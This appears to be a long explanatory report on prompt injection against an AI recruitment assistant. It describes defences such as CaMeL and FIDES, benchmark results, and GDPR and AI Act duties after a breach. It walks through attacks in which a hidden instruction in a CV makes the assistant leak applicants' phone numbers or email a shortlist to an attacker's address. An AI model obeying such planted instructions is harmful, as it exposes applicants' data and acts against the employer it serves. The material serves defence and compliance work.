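| Changes and outside communication | It reads CVs and notes and displays an answer in plain text | Automatic emails and saved summaries |

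A CV is both untrustworthy and private, so an assistant that compares applicants always has the first two properties and must either give up the third or ask for approval. A session with only one CV is safer than it may look, because an assistant that obeyed an injected instruction could leak little beyond what the applicant already knows.

An agent can also change its properties during a session. In Meta's example, an agent researches something online, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Starting a new session with an empty context window also resets the count, but only if no planted content carries over. A saved summary of the doctored CV is still untrustworthy input, even if a colleague saved it, and the company needs provenance records to recognise it as such.

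Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly and that the rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answers. It classes such misinformation as lower-consequence. That is reasonable for an email assistant, but in recruitment a false answer could keep someone from getting a job.

### Attacks inside an authorised action

An attacker can sometimes succeed by changing a detail of a task the user did request. Suppose the recruiter asks the assistant to email a shortlist to the hiring manager, but the attacker has planted a note giving a new address for shortlists. The assistant uses the email tool as requested but sends the shortlist to the wrong person.

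Dingeto and Leeney, who work for the software company StackOne, built AgentRedBench to test attacks like this. It has 215 scenarios in simulated versions of 24 business services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In each one, a user makes an ordinary request and the agent reads a record that the attacker has altered. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes new attack text for each run, with up to five attempts and feedback on its failures, and also judges the results. In a sample of 178 attempts that GPT-5.4 also judged, the two models agreed 92% of the time on whether harm had occurred.

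Without a defence, attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32% of scenarios and against Gemini 3 Flash in 81%, with the other six models in between. These rates are upper bounds, because the researchers counted partial successes and kept only those of 1,731 candidate scenarios in which an attack had at least partly worked on Claude Haiku 4.5. The ranking of the models is therefore more informative than the percentages.

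The successful attacks changed an email's recipient or content, or put a harmful link in the agent's answer. Two other types, which tried to make the agent exceed its permissions, succeeded at most 2% of the time. In those scenarios, the user had set an explicit limit, such as updating only a record's description. A recruiter can set similar limits at no cost by naming the recipient and the records to use.

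The proposed defence, AgentRedGuard, is a small classifier that checks each tool's output before the agent reads it. On scenarios where attacks had succeeded before, it cut the success rate from 86–88% to 10–11% for three models. It raised no false alarms on 110 harmless records, but with so few records the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%. It detected 99% of attacks written by the models that had supplied its training data, but 86–90% of those written by other models. The main comparison replayed the same attack texts with the guard switched on, so it doesn't show how well the guard would work against attackers who rewrite their text to evade it.

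### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Other designs don't try to recognise the attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to build such an agent:

| Pattern | In the recruitment assistant | What planted text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed commands and never reads the results | Nothing through the model |
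| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any CV | Change the wording of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each CV and returns only fixed fields or a score | Inflate the applicant's own score |
| Dual model | A model without tools reads the CVs, and the model with tools receives only labels standing for its results | Change the text behind a label |
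| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before anyone opens a CV | Change the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the recruiter's prompt before the model writes up the results | Act through the results themselves |

Context minimisation mainly protects against harmful text in the user's own prompt, such as the poisoned templates described earlier.

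One of the paper's case studies is a CV-screening assistant. If a single model reads all the CVs together, one applicant can tell it to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. With a separate model for each CV, the applicant can raise only their own score. Software then ranks the scores and can fill in a sentence such as "this candidate has three more years of experience than the next". The recruiter loses some detail, because career histories don't always fit fixed fields. The false payroll claim still counts in the applicant's favour.

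### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, combines the dual-model and code patterns with labels on data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. Suppose a recruiter asks the assistant to send Dana, the payroll manager, a summary of the applicants who have run a team.

1. A planning model reads only the recruiter's request. It writes a short program that finds the CVs, extracts each applicant's experience, writes a summary and emails it to Dana.
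2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs information from a CV, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the second model's answer with labels recording where it came from and who may read it. Anything the program derives from that answer keeps track of its origins.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or blocks the call.

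The instruction in the doctored CV reaches only the model without tools, so it can't add an email to the program or change Dana's address, though it can distort the summary. If the program took the recipient's address from the CV, the address would keep its untrusted label, as in an example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). A policy could then let the assistant send an interview time to that address but not an interviewer's notes.

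Labels matter because a fixed plan doesn't protect the data that passes through it. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, show this with a version of CaMeL that operates a computer by looking at its screen. The planner prepared for common events such as cookie pop-ups, so when an advertisement contained a fake pop-up, the agent followed its plan exactly and went to an attacker's website. Similarly, a program that invites every applicant who has led ten people will invite one who falsely claims to have done so.

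CaMeL also checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a task may run for a long time before a policy blocks its last step. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before it starts. It could enforce a rule that a person must approve each rejection email before it goes out. If the program breaks the rule, the planning model receives an example of the violation and can try to repair the program. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

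### FIDES and its labels

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, chooses its next action after each step instead of planning everything in advance. Every piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When the assistant combines two documents, only people who may read both may read the result:

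readers(summary) = readers(CV) ∩ readers(note)

If the recruiter, the hiring manager and Dana may read the CV, but only the recruiter and the hiring manager may read the interview note, a summary of both documents can't go to Dana. If either document is untrusted, the summary is untrusted too.

Two policies use these labels. The first allows an action with consequences only if untrusted text did not influence the decision to take it. The second allows information to be sent only if every recipient is entitled to read it. The second policy alone wouldn't stop an injected instruction, but it would limit what the instruction could leak.

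A simple agent couldn't continue after reading its first CV, because everything it decided afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text under a variable name and giving the planning model only the name. If the planner needs information from the text, a model without tools can read it and answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A CV can still cause a false "yes", but a yes-or-no answer can't carry a new instruction to the planner.

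Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against a basic agent and never against FIDES with its policies on. The table shows the share of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed without an attack:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
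| Basic, with policies | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

With GPT-4o, average task completion across the four settings fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. The paper calls this loss modest, which is hard to accept. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o mishandling the variables. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's score in the travel setting from 41% to 68%, so newer models would probably lose less.

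The perfect security score also depended on favourable labels. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing where the next attack will come from. If an interviewer pastes part of the doctored CV into a note and the software labels the note as trusted, the policies won't stop the instruction.

FIDES also blocks only direct flows of data, so an outsider who can observe the assistant's actions may still infer some of the data from them. For example, if the assistant invites only applicants with positive interview notes, an invitation reveals that the applicant's notes were positive.

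### The cost in completed tasks

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks that contained no attack, while SecureClaw completed 59. The comparison required changes to CaMeL's code, which may have lowered its score. CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on the median task it used about 2.8 times as much input and 2.7 times as much output as an undefended agent.

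Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that AgentDojo flatters systems that plan in advance, because only six of its 97 tasks require a change of plan. Every one of the 60 tasks in their own benchmark does. These are some of the results, with GPT-4o except where the table gives another model:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
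| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent, which updates tool permissions during a task | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT, which checks departures from an initial plan | 30% | 1% |
| Meta SecAlign, a specially trained Llama model | 55% | 9% |

CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, so a stronger model alone may not solve the problem. But the benchmark contains only the kind of task CaMeL handles worst, and the researchers, several of whom also helped to develop DRIFT, told the agents not to ask users for confirmation. Many of a recruiter's requests, such as listing applicants with a certain certificate, are easy to plan in advance. It is harder to plan for a request to do whatever a manager's email says, which is also the kind of request that gives planted text the most influence.

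*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that vague requests are riskier, with attacks succeeding much more often when the user named no action and let the content the assistant read determine it. The attacking software had no information about the defence and revised its text based only on whether each attempt had worked. One filter blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini, but 28% of the revised attacks succeeded against it. Of the five defences that had nearly eliminated the fixed attacks on that model, only Progent remained effective against the revised ones. Progent restricts what the agent may do, so rewording an instruction helps the attacker less.

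None of these controls corrects a false statement in an answer. If the recruiter asks who has run a payroll team, the assistant can name the applicant without sending anything, opening a forbidden file or breaking a flow rule. A label can show that the claim came from a CV, but every applicant's CV has the same untrusted label, so the recruiter can't use it to distinguish the false claim from the honest ones.

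## When a poisoned document causes a personal data breach

Suppose the hidden instruction in the doctored CV has made the recruiter's browser send 40 applicants' names and phone numbers to another applicant's server. The company now has legal duties, one with a three-day deadline. These duties depend on what happened to the personal data. If the CV had only got its author an interview, the company would probably have nothing to report.

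### Which attacks count as a breach

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to one of the listed effects on personal data. The breach of security doesn't have to be a break-in. In June 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national authorities, adopted a draft reporting form. That draft, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for personal data breach notification* (2026), lists emails sent by mistake and data displayed to the wrong recipient among the possible incidents. So if an assistant sends data to someone with no right to it, the company can't use the fact that every search passed the permission check to argue that its security held.

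The form divides breaches into losses of confidentiality (disclosure or access), integrity (alteration) and availability (destruction or loss of access). Applied to the attacks described so far, the definition gives these results:

| What the attack does | Type of loss | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends applicants' phone numbers to an outside server | Confidentiality | Yes |
| Reveals to an outsider that a named worker's CV is in the store | Confidentiality | Yes, because the fact that someone applied is personal data |
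| Makes the assistant overwrite an interviewer's note | Integrity | Yes |
| Makes the assistant save a false summary of a rival | Integrity | Arguably |
| Makes the assistant refuse to discuss a rival | Availability | Only if staff have no other practical way to find the file |
| Exaggerates the author's own experience | None | Probably not |

It is hard to say whether the false summary counts as an alteration of personal data. If recruiters work from it, an outsider has in effect changed the company's record of that person. On a narrow reading, though, the attack has only added a document, because the original CV and notes are still intact. The form lists the use of modified data that is "no longer valid" as a likely consequence of an integrity breach, which fits this situation well. It would be safer for the company to treat the summary as an alteration.

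A refusal is a weaker case because the recruiter can still open the rival's file, so the company has only lost one way of finding the data. But the form's instructions are to assess availability from the affected person's perspective, and a rival whom recruiters overlook for a month may lose the job.

*AI in Business Operations*, by the Austrian law firm E+H, makes a similar distinction. An incorrect answer alone doesn't trigger a duty to notify, but unauthorised disclosure, alteration or loss of personal data may. The firm warns companies not to dismiss such incidents as "model errors".

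### False answers that leak nothing

Suppose someone emails the recruiter a false claim that an applicant's last employer dismissed her for theft. The assistant retrieves the email and repeats the claim to the hiring manager as fact. No data has left the company and no stored record has changed, so there is probably no breach to report.

The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) still applies to the answer. Personal data must be accurate, and the controller must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account what the data are used for. A company should therefore expect to check data used in a hiring decision more carefully than data used for a mailing list.

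The assistant's answer states the allegation as fact, whereas "An unverified email alleges that her employer dismissed her" would report it accurately. Keeping a record of each passage's source helps the company stay accurate even when nobody can establish whether the allegation is true.

The applicant has a right to have false data corrected, but she first has to learn that it exists. The duty to inform people of a breach doesn't help her if there was no breach. She could ask the company for a copy of her data, but the false sentence may exist only in a hiring manager's chat history, where a search of her file would miss it.

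The doctored CV raises a different problem, because its false payroll claim helps the applicant it describes and harms her rivals, whose own data remain accurate. The accuracy principle requires the company to take reasonable steps to check and correct the claim, for instance by asking for a reference, but it gives the rivals little basis for a complaint.

The maximum fine for violating the accuracy principle is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is twice the maximum for failing to report a breach, so a company that watches only for leaks overlooks the larger potential fine.

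False information in an AI agent's memory can be both an accuracy problem and a security problem. In a January 2026 report on AI agents, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned that inaccurate information in a system's memory can undermine accuracy at scale, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Another law firm, Slaughter and May, notes that the ICO also lists attackers inserting false or malicious information into that memory as a new type of security risk.

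### Security suited to the risk

Article 32 requires controllers and processors to choose security measures that suit the risk and to test them regularly. When choosing, they must consider the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing, and how likely and how serious the harm to people would be.

The article doesn't require perfect security. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach doesn't by itself prove the security measures were inadequate, but that the controller has to prove they were adequate.

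A company could use the first half of that ruling to argue that it did nothing wrong, because no known defence stops every planted instruction. The counterargument seems stronger. The weakness is well known, so anyone who connects a language model to applicants' files should plan for it, and limits on what an assistant can access and send work even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. Blocking outside images in the chat window costs very little, and a company that hadn't done so would struggle to defend itself. It would have a much better case if it had blocked them and then lost data through an unknown flaw on its provider's servers.

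The ICO takes a similar view in its January report. Organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate, and the design of an agent affects how the law applies to it. The report's examples of poor design include agents connected to databases they don't need for their tasks, and agents whose activity nobody can monitor or stop. Slaughter and May point out that the report is not formal guidance.

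The ICO's more specific guidance from May, *Five steps to protect your organisation from AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), names indirect prompt injection as one of the main risks. It tells organisations to layer their defences, give systems only the access they need, put security requirements in supplier contracts and monitor for unexpected data transfers. Organisations whose AI tools process high-risk personal data should also have a data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks to people) and safeguards against attacks on the AI itself. After this warning, a UK employer could hardly claim that an attack through a CV was unforeseeable.

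The ICO's warning cites no enforcement case involving prompt injection. *ICO Guidance*, by the security vendor Kiteworks, presents the ICO's £14 million fine on the outsourcing company Capita in October 2025 as the relevant precedent, because it concerned the measures required by Article 32. That fine followed a conventional ransomware attack in 2023. It shows that the ICO will punish weak security, but it offers little help in judging a company with sound basic security whose model followed instructions in a CV.

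### Telling the authority and the applicants

Under Article 33, the controller must report a breach to its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to result in a risk to people. Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected only when the risk to their rights and freedoms is high. The EFDPO (2026), a federation of data protection officers, asked the EDPB to separate these two assessments more clearly in its form and to explain that companies don't have to report every breach. They must still keep a record of every breach.

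In the CV example, the company should report the leak of names and phone numbers to the authority. The recipient could call the 40 applicants, impersonate the recruiter or tell an applicant's current employer about the job search. Whether this is a high risk is debatable, but the company has good reason to tell the applicants, because a warning would help them recognise a call from a fake recruiter.

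If the leak had included an interviewer's note about an applicant's illness, the company would almost certainly have to tell that applicant. If the chat window had blocked the image, no data would have reached the outside server, so the company would have no leak to report, though it would still have an attempted attack to investigate and a reason to remove the CV.

Under Article 34, the company doesn't have to contact people individually if encryption made the data unreadable to the recipient, if later measures have removed the high risk, or if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. In the last case, it must instead make a public announcement or do something equally effective. Deleting the doctored CV from the index would not remove the high risk, because the phone numbers are already on someone else's server.

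### When the request leaves from the provider's servers

The 72-hour notification period starts when the controller becomes aware of the breach. That moment is hard to determine if the leaked data never passed through the company's own network, as in the ShadowLeak attack.

The usual test for when a controller is aware of a breach comes from the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). A controller is aware when it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. It may first investigate briefly whether this has happened. If a processor discovers the breach, the controller normally becomes aware when the processor tells it.

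In the CV example, the events might run as follows:

| Time | Event | Effect on the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | The assistant sends the phone numbers from the provider's servers | None, because nobody has noticed |
| Tuesday, 16:00 | The provider's monitoring flags the request | The provider investigates |
| Wednesday, 09:00 | The provider confirms that the request contained personal data | The provider must tell the company without undue delay |
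| Wednesday, 15:00 | The provider tells the company | The company's 72 hours start |
| Saturday, 15:00 | | The 72 hours end |

The 72 hours include weekends. If the company still doesn't know how many applicants the leak affected, it can send an incomplete report on Saturday and add the rest later.

A vaguer message would make the moment of awareness less clear. If the provider reported only "unusual traffic" on Wednesday, the company could reasonably take a short time to find out what data had left, but it could not postpone awareness by ignoring the message. Tfeyl (2026), a Paris lawyer who works as an outside data protection officer, writes in *Contribution to the Public Consultation on the EDPB Template* that the moment of awareness is often legally ambiguous, particularly for small companies without a security team. She wants the EDPB to print its own test for awareness next to the relevant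 field in the template.

The GDPR requires processors to notify controllers "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in hours. If the provider waits two weeks, the company's 72 hours haven't started, and the applicants have been exposed for two weeks without a warning. The company can fix this by requiring notice in its contract within a set time, such as 24 hours, along with the relevant logs.

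Recruitment software often involves more than two parties. The employer may rent the assistant from a software firm, which sends the text to a model developer, whose model runs on a cloud company's servers. A breach warning may have to pass through each company. The ICO's January report lists among the new risks of agents the difficulty of assigning controller and processor roles in such chains. Lewis Silkin recommends settling the roles at every layer and writing the responsibilities into the contracts.

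Roles can also differ by purpose. A model developer that processes CVs only on the employer's behalf is a processor. If it also decides to keep the conversations to improve its own products, it becomes a controller for that use and has its own duty to report a breach of the data it kept.

Both sides have security duties under Article 32, but they control different things. For example, only Microsoft could have fixed EchoLeak, while it was up to the customer alone to decide whether Copilot needed access to a particular mailbox or site.

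### Flaws with no known victims

When a provider announces that it has fixed a flaw like EchoLeak, its customers learn that outsiders could have taken their data. That possibility alone is not a personal data breach, because Article 4(12) requires actual disclosure, access, alteration or loss, and a flaw that nobody exploited caused none of these. Researchers who demonstrate an attack on their own test accounts don't expose customers' data either.

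But "no known victims" may only mean that nobody has found any. The EDPB's form lets a company answer that someone "likely" took the data, even without evidence, or that it can't assess what happened. The company needs reasonable evidence to answer that nobody took the data.

After such an announcement, the company should therefore ask the provider whether the flaw affected its account and look for traces of its own. What it finds supports different conclusions:

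| What the company finds | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Only the provider's announcement | A past weakness, with no sign of an attack |
| A matching planted instruction in the mailbox or index | An attempt |
| A search record showing that a question retrieved the instruction | The model probably read it and may have obeyed |
| A saved answer with applicants' data in an image address | The model obeyed, and the data probably left |
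| A record of the outgoing request | The data left |

A company that finds evidence from either of the last two rows should treat itself as aware. The third row is difficult because models follow planted instructions only some of the time. If the company can't recover the saved answer, the cautious choice is to send the authority an incomplete report, which the EDPB's form would let it withdraw later if it found no risk.

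Logs support these conclusions only if they cover the route the data took, and a missing entry is evidence only if the system would have recorded the event. The company's own network records would not show a leak like ShadowLeak, and if Bing or Teams forwarded the data, they would show only ordinary traffic to Microsoft. A company should therefore know in advance what its provider logs and how quickly it can get a copy.

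*Response to Public Consultation* (Das, 2026) asks the EDPB to distinguish attempted, prevented, partial and completed disclosures, and to have companies say what kind of evidence they have. A policy that forbids a transfer is weak evidence, a setting meant to block it is somewhat better, and a record showing that the software refused that particular transfer is much stronger. Das is an inventor promoting his own design for controlling the release of data, but the distinctions are useful without it. He adds that a company can't rule out a breach just because nobody exported a file, since an AI system can disclose the same data in its answers or over many small replies.

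Detailed logs create their own privacy risk because, as E+H note, chat histories and logs may contain personal data and other sensitive information. A log complete enough to prove that 40 phone numbers leaked probably contains those numbers, so the company has to protect it as carefully as the CVs.

### The draft notification form

The EDPB's form offers 25 choices for the nature of an incident, including phishing, ransomware and a lost device, but not prompt injection. A company reporting the CV leak could choose data exfiltration, an exploited vulnerability or "other", and explain the rest in a text box. Two companies with identical incidents might therefore choose different categories.

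Tfeyl asks for three new choices: unintended disclosure in an AI system's output, data poisoning or an adversarial attack on a model, and "Unauthorised access via prompt injection". Authorities could then count these incidents. Most public evidence on prompt injection comes from researchers who looked for it, so even rough counts from companies would help. The counts would still miss every attack that a company failed to recognise, and the phrase "unauthorised access" fits some cases badly. In the CV example, the assistant was authorised to access the data but not to disclose it.

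By contrast, Craddock, in *Comments on the EDPB Template [2026] for personal data breach notification*, complains that the form separates questions that belong together, such as the nature of an incident and its likely consequences, and doesn't match how companies manage incidents. He also worries about companies reporting incidents that don't meet the legal threshold, which adds to the workload of authorities already short of resources. Three extra choices would add little to that workload, but Das's longer set of fields could add a lot.

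The EDPB (2026) took comments until 5 August and said it would then decide when authorities should start using the common form. Companies already have to supply the information that Article 33 requires.

### Proposed changes to the notice rules

The European Commission proposed changes to breach reporting in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the authority, would report only higher-risk breaches, and would use a common EU form. These proposals are not yet law and are separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026.

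The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council, have changed their position on the deadline. A draft of 21 May by the Council of the EU (2026) replaced 96 hours with the original 72, but still limited reporting to breaches likely to result in a high risk. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), that position returns to 96 hours and also revises which breaches companies must report.

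Talks can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, White reported on 22 October in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The final rules could look quite different, since members of the Parliament proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the data protection and online privacy parts, which the privacy group noyb covers in its *Ranking* (2026). For now, the 72-hour deadline and the lower risk threshold still apply.

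In the CV example, an extra day would only move the deadline from Saturday to Sunday afternoon. The higher threshold would matter more. If the company judged that the leaked phone numbers posed a risk but not a high one, it would no longer have to tell anyone outside the company. The authority would hear mainly about breaches serious enough for the company to tell the applicants too. This would spare authorities many minor reports, but they would also see fewer of the small incidents that might reveal a new kind of attack.

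Two other changes in the May draft could affect AI systems. The EDPB would have to publish lists of circumstances in which a breach is, and is not, likely to cause a high risk, and it could include leaks through AI assistants. The draft would also extend the duty of data protection by design to processors. That duty currently binds only controllers, so it applies more directly to a company that rents an assistant than to the firm that designed it.

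### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds security duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. *When AI Is Hijacked* (2026), by the German law firm Heuking, notes that agents used in human resources may fall into this class. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, as the recruitment assistant does.

Article 15 requires such systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. A hidden instruction in a CV fits that description. Planted passages are harder to match to the particular attacks the article lists. In the article, "data poisoning" means tampering with training data, so it doesn't cover a passage planted in a document store. The closest match is inputs designed to make a model err. If an instruction leaks records, "confidentiality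 attacks" may also apply. The ICO uses "data poisoning" more broadly, to include manipulating a model's outputs.

A false claim in ordinary visible text is harder to bring under Article 15. The applicant has lied, but the company invited her to submit a CV, and it isn't clear that a lie exploits a vulnerability in the system. The article separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. A system that repeats every applicant's claims as fact might fail that requirement even if nobody attacked it.

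Most of these duties fall on the provider, the party that develops the system or puts its name on it. An employer that only uses the system has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep the logs under its control. But an employer that turns a general-purpose assistant into a tool for ranking applicants can itself become the provider of a high-risk system. A company that connects a chatbot to its CV store may not realise it has taken on this role.

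The July amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until the December date, the security duties of a company attacked through a CV come mainly from the GDPR.

The Act also has reporting rules. Tfeyl points out that the same incident could require a report to the data protection authority within 72 hours and a second report, usually within 15 days, to the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems. She wants the EDPB's form to include a field linking the two reports. The second report is mainly the provider's duty, so an employer that only uses the assistant would usually have to meet only the GDPR deadline.

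### Notification laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 33, so companies follow state laws and rules for particular industries. Most state laws apply only to listed types of data. California, for example, usually requires notification when someone acquires, without authorisation, a person's name together with an item such as a Social Security number, a driver's licence number or medical information, or login details for an online account. New York also covers unauthorised access. Some states don't require a company to notify people if it finds that harm is unlikely.

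Under most of these laws, the company in the CV example would not have to notify anyone about the leaked names and phone numbers, but it would if the assistant had also found and leaked recent hires' Social Security numbers from the same mailbox. An attack that only changed a record or planted a false summary would generally not require notification, because these laws centre on outsiders obtaining data.

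## Governing the sources, the index and the copies

The company still has the doctored CV and everything the assistant wrote from it, whether or not it has to report the attack. How hard these are to clean up depends on earlier decisions about which documents to accept, what to record about them and how long to keep them. Data protection authorities have published advice on those decisions, but most of it was written for ordinary operation rather than for attacks.

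### The German guidance

The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, issued guidance on retrieval-augmented systems in October 2025. In the accompanying press release, the Datenschutzkonferenz (2025) tells companies and public bodies to assess each use individually.

The authorities are fairly positive about the technology, mainly because it moves facts out of the model and into documents. A company can correct or delete a file more easily than something a model learned in training, so answers about people can become more accurate. A document store can also limit what each user sees through ordinary roles and permissions, which isn't possible for information stored in the model itself. The authorities therefore accept that such a system may handle even health data and criminal records if the company meets the other legal requirements.

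Deletion is also easier, because each entry in the index has its own address and can have an ordinary retention period. People have the right to access, correct and erase their personal data in the prompts, answers, source documents and index, and the authorities expect companies to be able to honour these rights in most cases. The authorities consider the problem of honouring them inside the model largely unsolved. They also warn that a model may combine a retrieved CV with something it learned about the same person in training. This could break the rule that a company may use personal data only for the purpose it collected them for, and the answer might not show that the model had combined the two.

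These benefits depend partly on the set-up. Unless it says otherwise, the guidance assumes that the organisation runs the whole system on its own premises. Kaufmann and Eisenmenger point out in *LLMs with retrieval-augmented generation* that retrieval-augmented systems can also bring in more personal data and send it to outside parties. A company that rents its assistant does send personal data to an outside party, and it has to rely on its provider for much of the control the German authorities describe.

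The guidance deals with attacks only briefly. The authorities tell organisations to consider membership inference and data poisoning, citing the PoisonedRAG study, but do not mention prompt injection. They also suggest instructing the model to answer only from the documents, so that it does not rely on its training instead. This reduces invented answers, but it could help an attacker because it also tells the model to disregard knowledge that might contradict a planted claim. It makes little difference for the payroll claim, since the model probably has no information about the applicant from its training.

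The authorities also advise against using documents from unknown or untrustworthy sources, citing the duty to inform people about the use of their data. A company can inform an applicant when she uploads her CV, so the advice need not exclude CVs, although a literal reading would rule out most of them. The applicant is a known source in that sense even if she has planted an instruction in the file, so the company can accept the CV but should still treat its text as untrusted. An anonymous email about an applicant is a poor source because it raises problems with both the duty to inform and the trustworthiness of the text.

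An organisation that uses external sources must check that it may lawfully use the data and that the data are suitable and accurate. The authorities conclude that web search regularly fails to meet these requirements. If a recruiter wants an applicant's online portfolio in the file, storing a copy that someone has checked would be safer than letting the assistant fetch the live page.

### Guidance from other authorities

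*Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), was revised in the same month and covers attacks more directly. The EDPS oversees the EU's own institutions, which follow a separate regulation similar to the GDPR. It tells them to adopt specific controls against prompt injection, use datasets only from trusted sources, and check even in-house datasets regularly. For the recruitment assistant, in-house datasets would include its own saved summaries. Institutions with retrieval systems should also test whether the system leaks personal data from its document store.

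In one EDPS example, an institution uses AI to summarise CVs and has staff check every summary against the applicant's documents. This check would catch the hidden payroll claim if staff read the displayed page rather than the extracted text, but it would miss the same claim if it were visible.

Guttenberg, Kram and colleagues (2026), in *Datenschutz bei KI-Projekten in der bayerischen Verwaltung*, advise public bodies in Bavaria to check for both poisoning and prompt injection. They suggest measures including restrictive access rights, a deletion plan, a backup plan and logging that complies with data protection law. They note that cloud services can make data hard to locate and delete, and they prefer isolated systems.

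*Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, a note from Bavaria's data protection commissioner (BayLfD), adds that embeddings usually remain personal data, because a similarity search can reveal what the original text was about. Deleting a CV but not its embeddings therefore usually leaves personal data in the index.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* in February 2026. According to the law firm Pearl Cohen, the guide discusses how hard it is to answer access and erasure requests when an agent's memory is complex. Its remedies include dividing the memory into compartments, cleaning it and setting strict retention periods. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* reports that the authority also lists memory poisoning and illicit access to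 logs as threats.

### Admitting a document

A company can turn this advice into rules for each kind of source. The recruitment company might use these:

| Source | Rule for admission | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded CV | Compare the displayed page with the extracted text, and have a person review any mismatch | Delays for some honest applicants |
| Outside email | Index only messages that a recruiter has filed under a vacancy | Recruiters forget to file some messages |
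| Interviewer's note | Accept notes only from staff assigned to the vacancy, and keep earlier versions | More stored data |
| Assistant's summary | Save it only after a recruiter approves it, with a list of its sources | Slower work |
| Web page | Store a checked copy with its address and date | The copy goes out of date |

The email rule would have kept out the unread messages that started the ReLeak attacks. It is less effective against messages that look relevant, because a recruiter may file one without noticing hidden text. Filed emails therefore need the same comparison as CVs.

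Organisations can also leave out data when they admit a document. The German authorities want them to remove or anonymise personal data that the system doesn't need. A CV may include a photograph, a date of birth and a home address, none of which helps a recruiter find candidates with payroll experience. If these details never enter the index, an injected instruction can't make the system retrieve them from there.

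### Provenance, purpose and retention

Every document the company admits needs a provenance record that stays attached to each of its passages and embeddings. At a minimum, the record should identify the document and its version, who submitted it and how, which vacancy it belongs to, who may edit it and when it is due for deletion. The file's author field is a poor substitute because the applicant controls it. The field also often contains a name, which the BayLfD's note treats as personal data in its own right.

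A summary needs one more entry, a list of the passages in the context window when the assistant wrote it. The list will include passages the model ignored, but a list that is too long is safer than one that misses a source. Software can then set the summary's labels from those of its sources:

trust(summary) = lowest trust of any source

deletion date(summary) = earliest deletion date of any source

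Suppose a CV is due for deletion on 31 March and an interviewer's note on 30 June. A summary of both should be deleted on 31 March, or it will keep the applicant's details after her CV is gone. The rule is awkward for a comparison of 40 applicants, which would have to be deleted with the first of their CVs. If the company still needs a comparison, it can write a new one from the remaining files.

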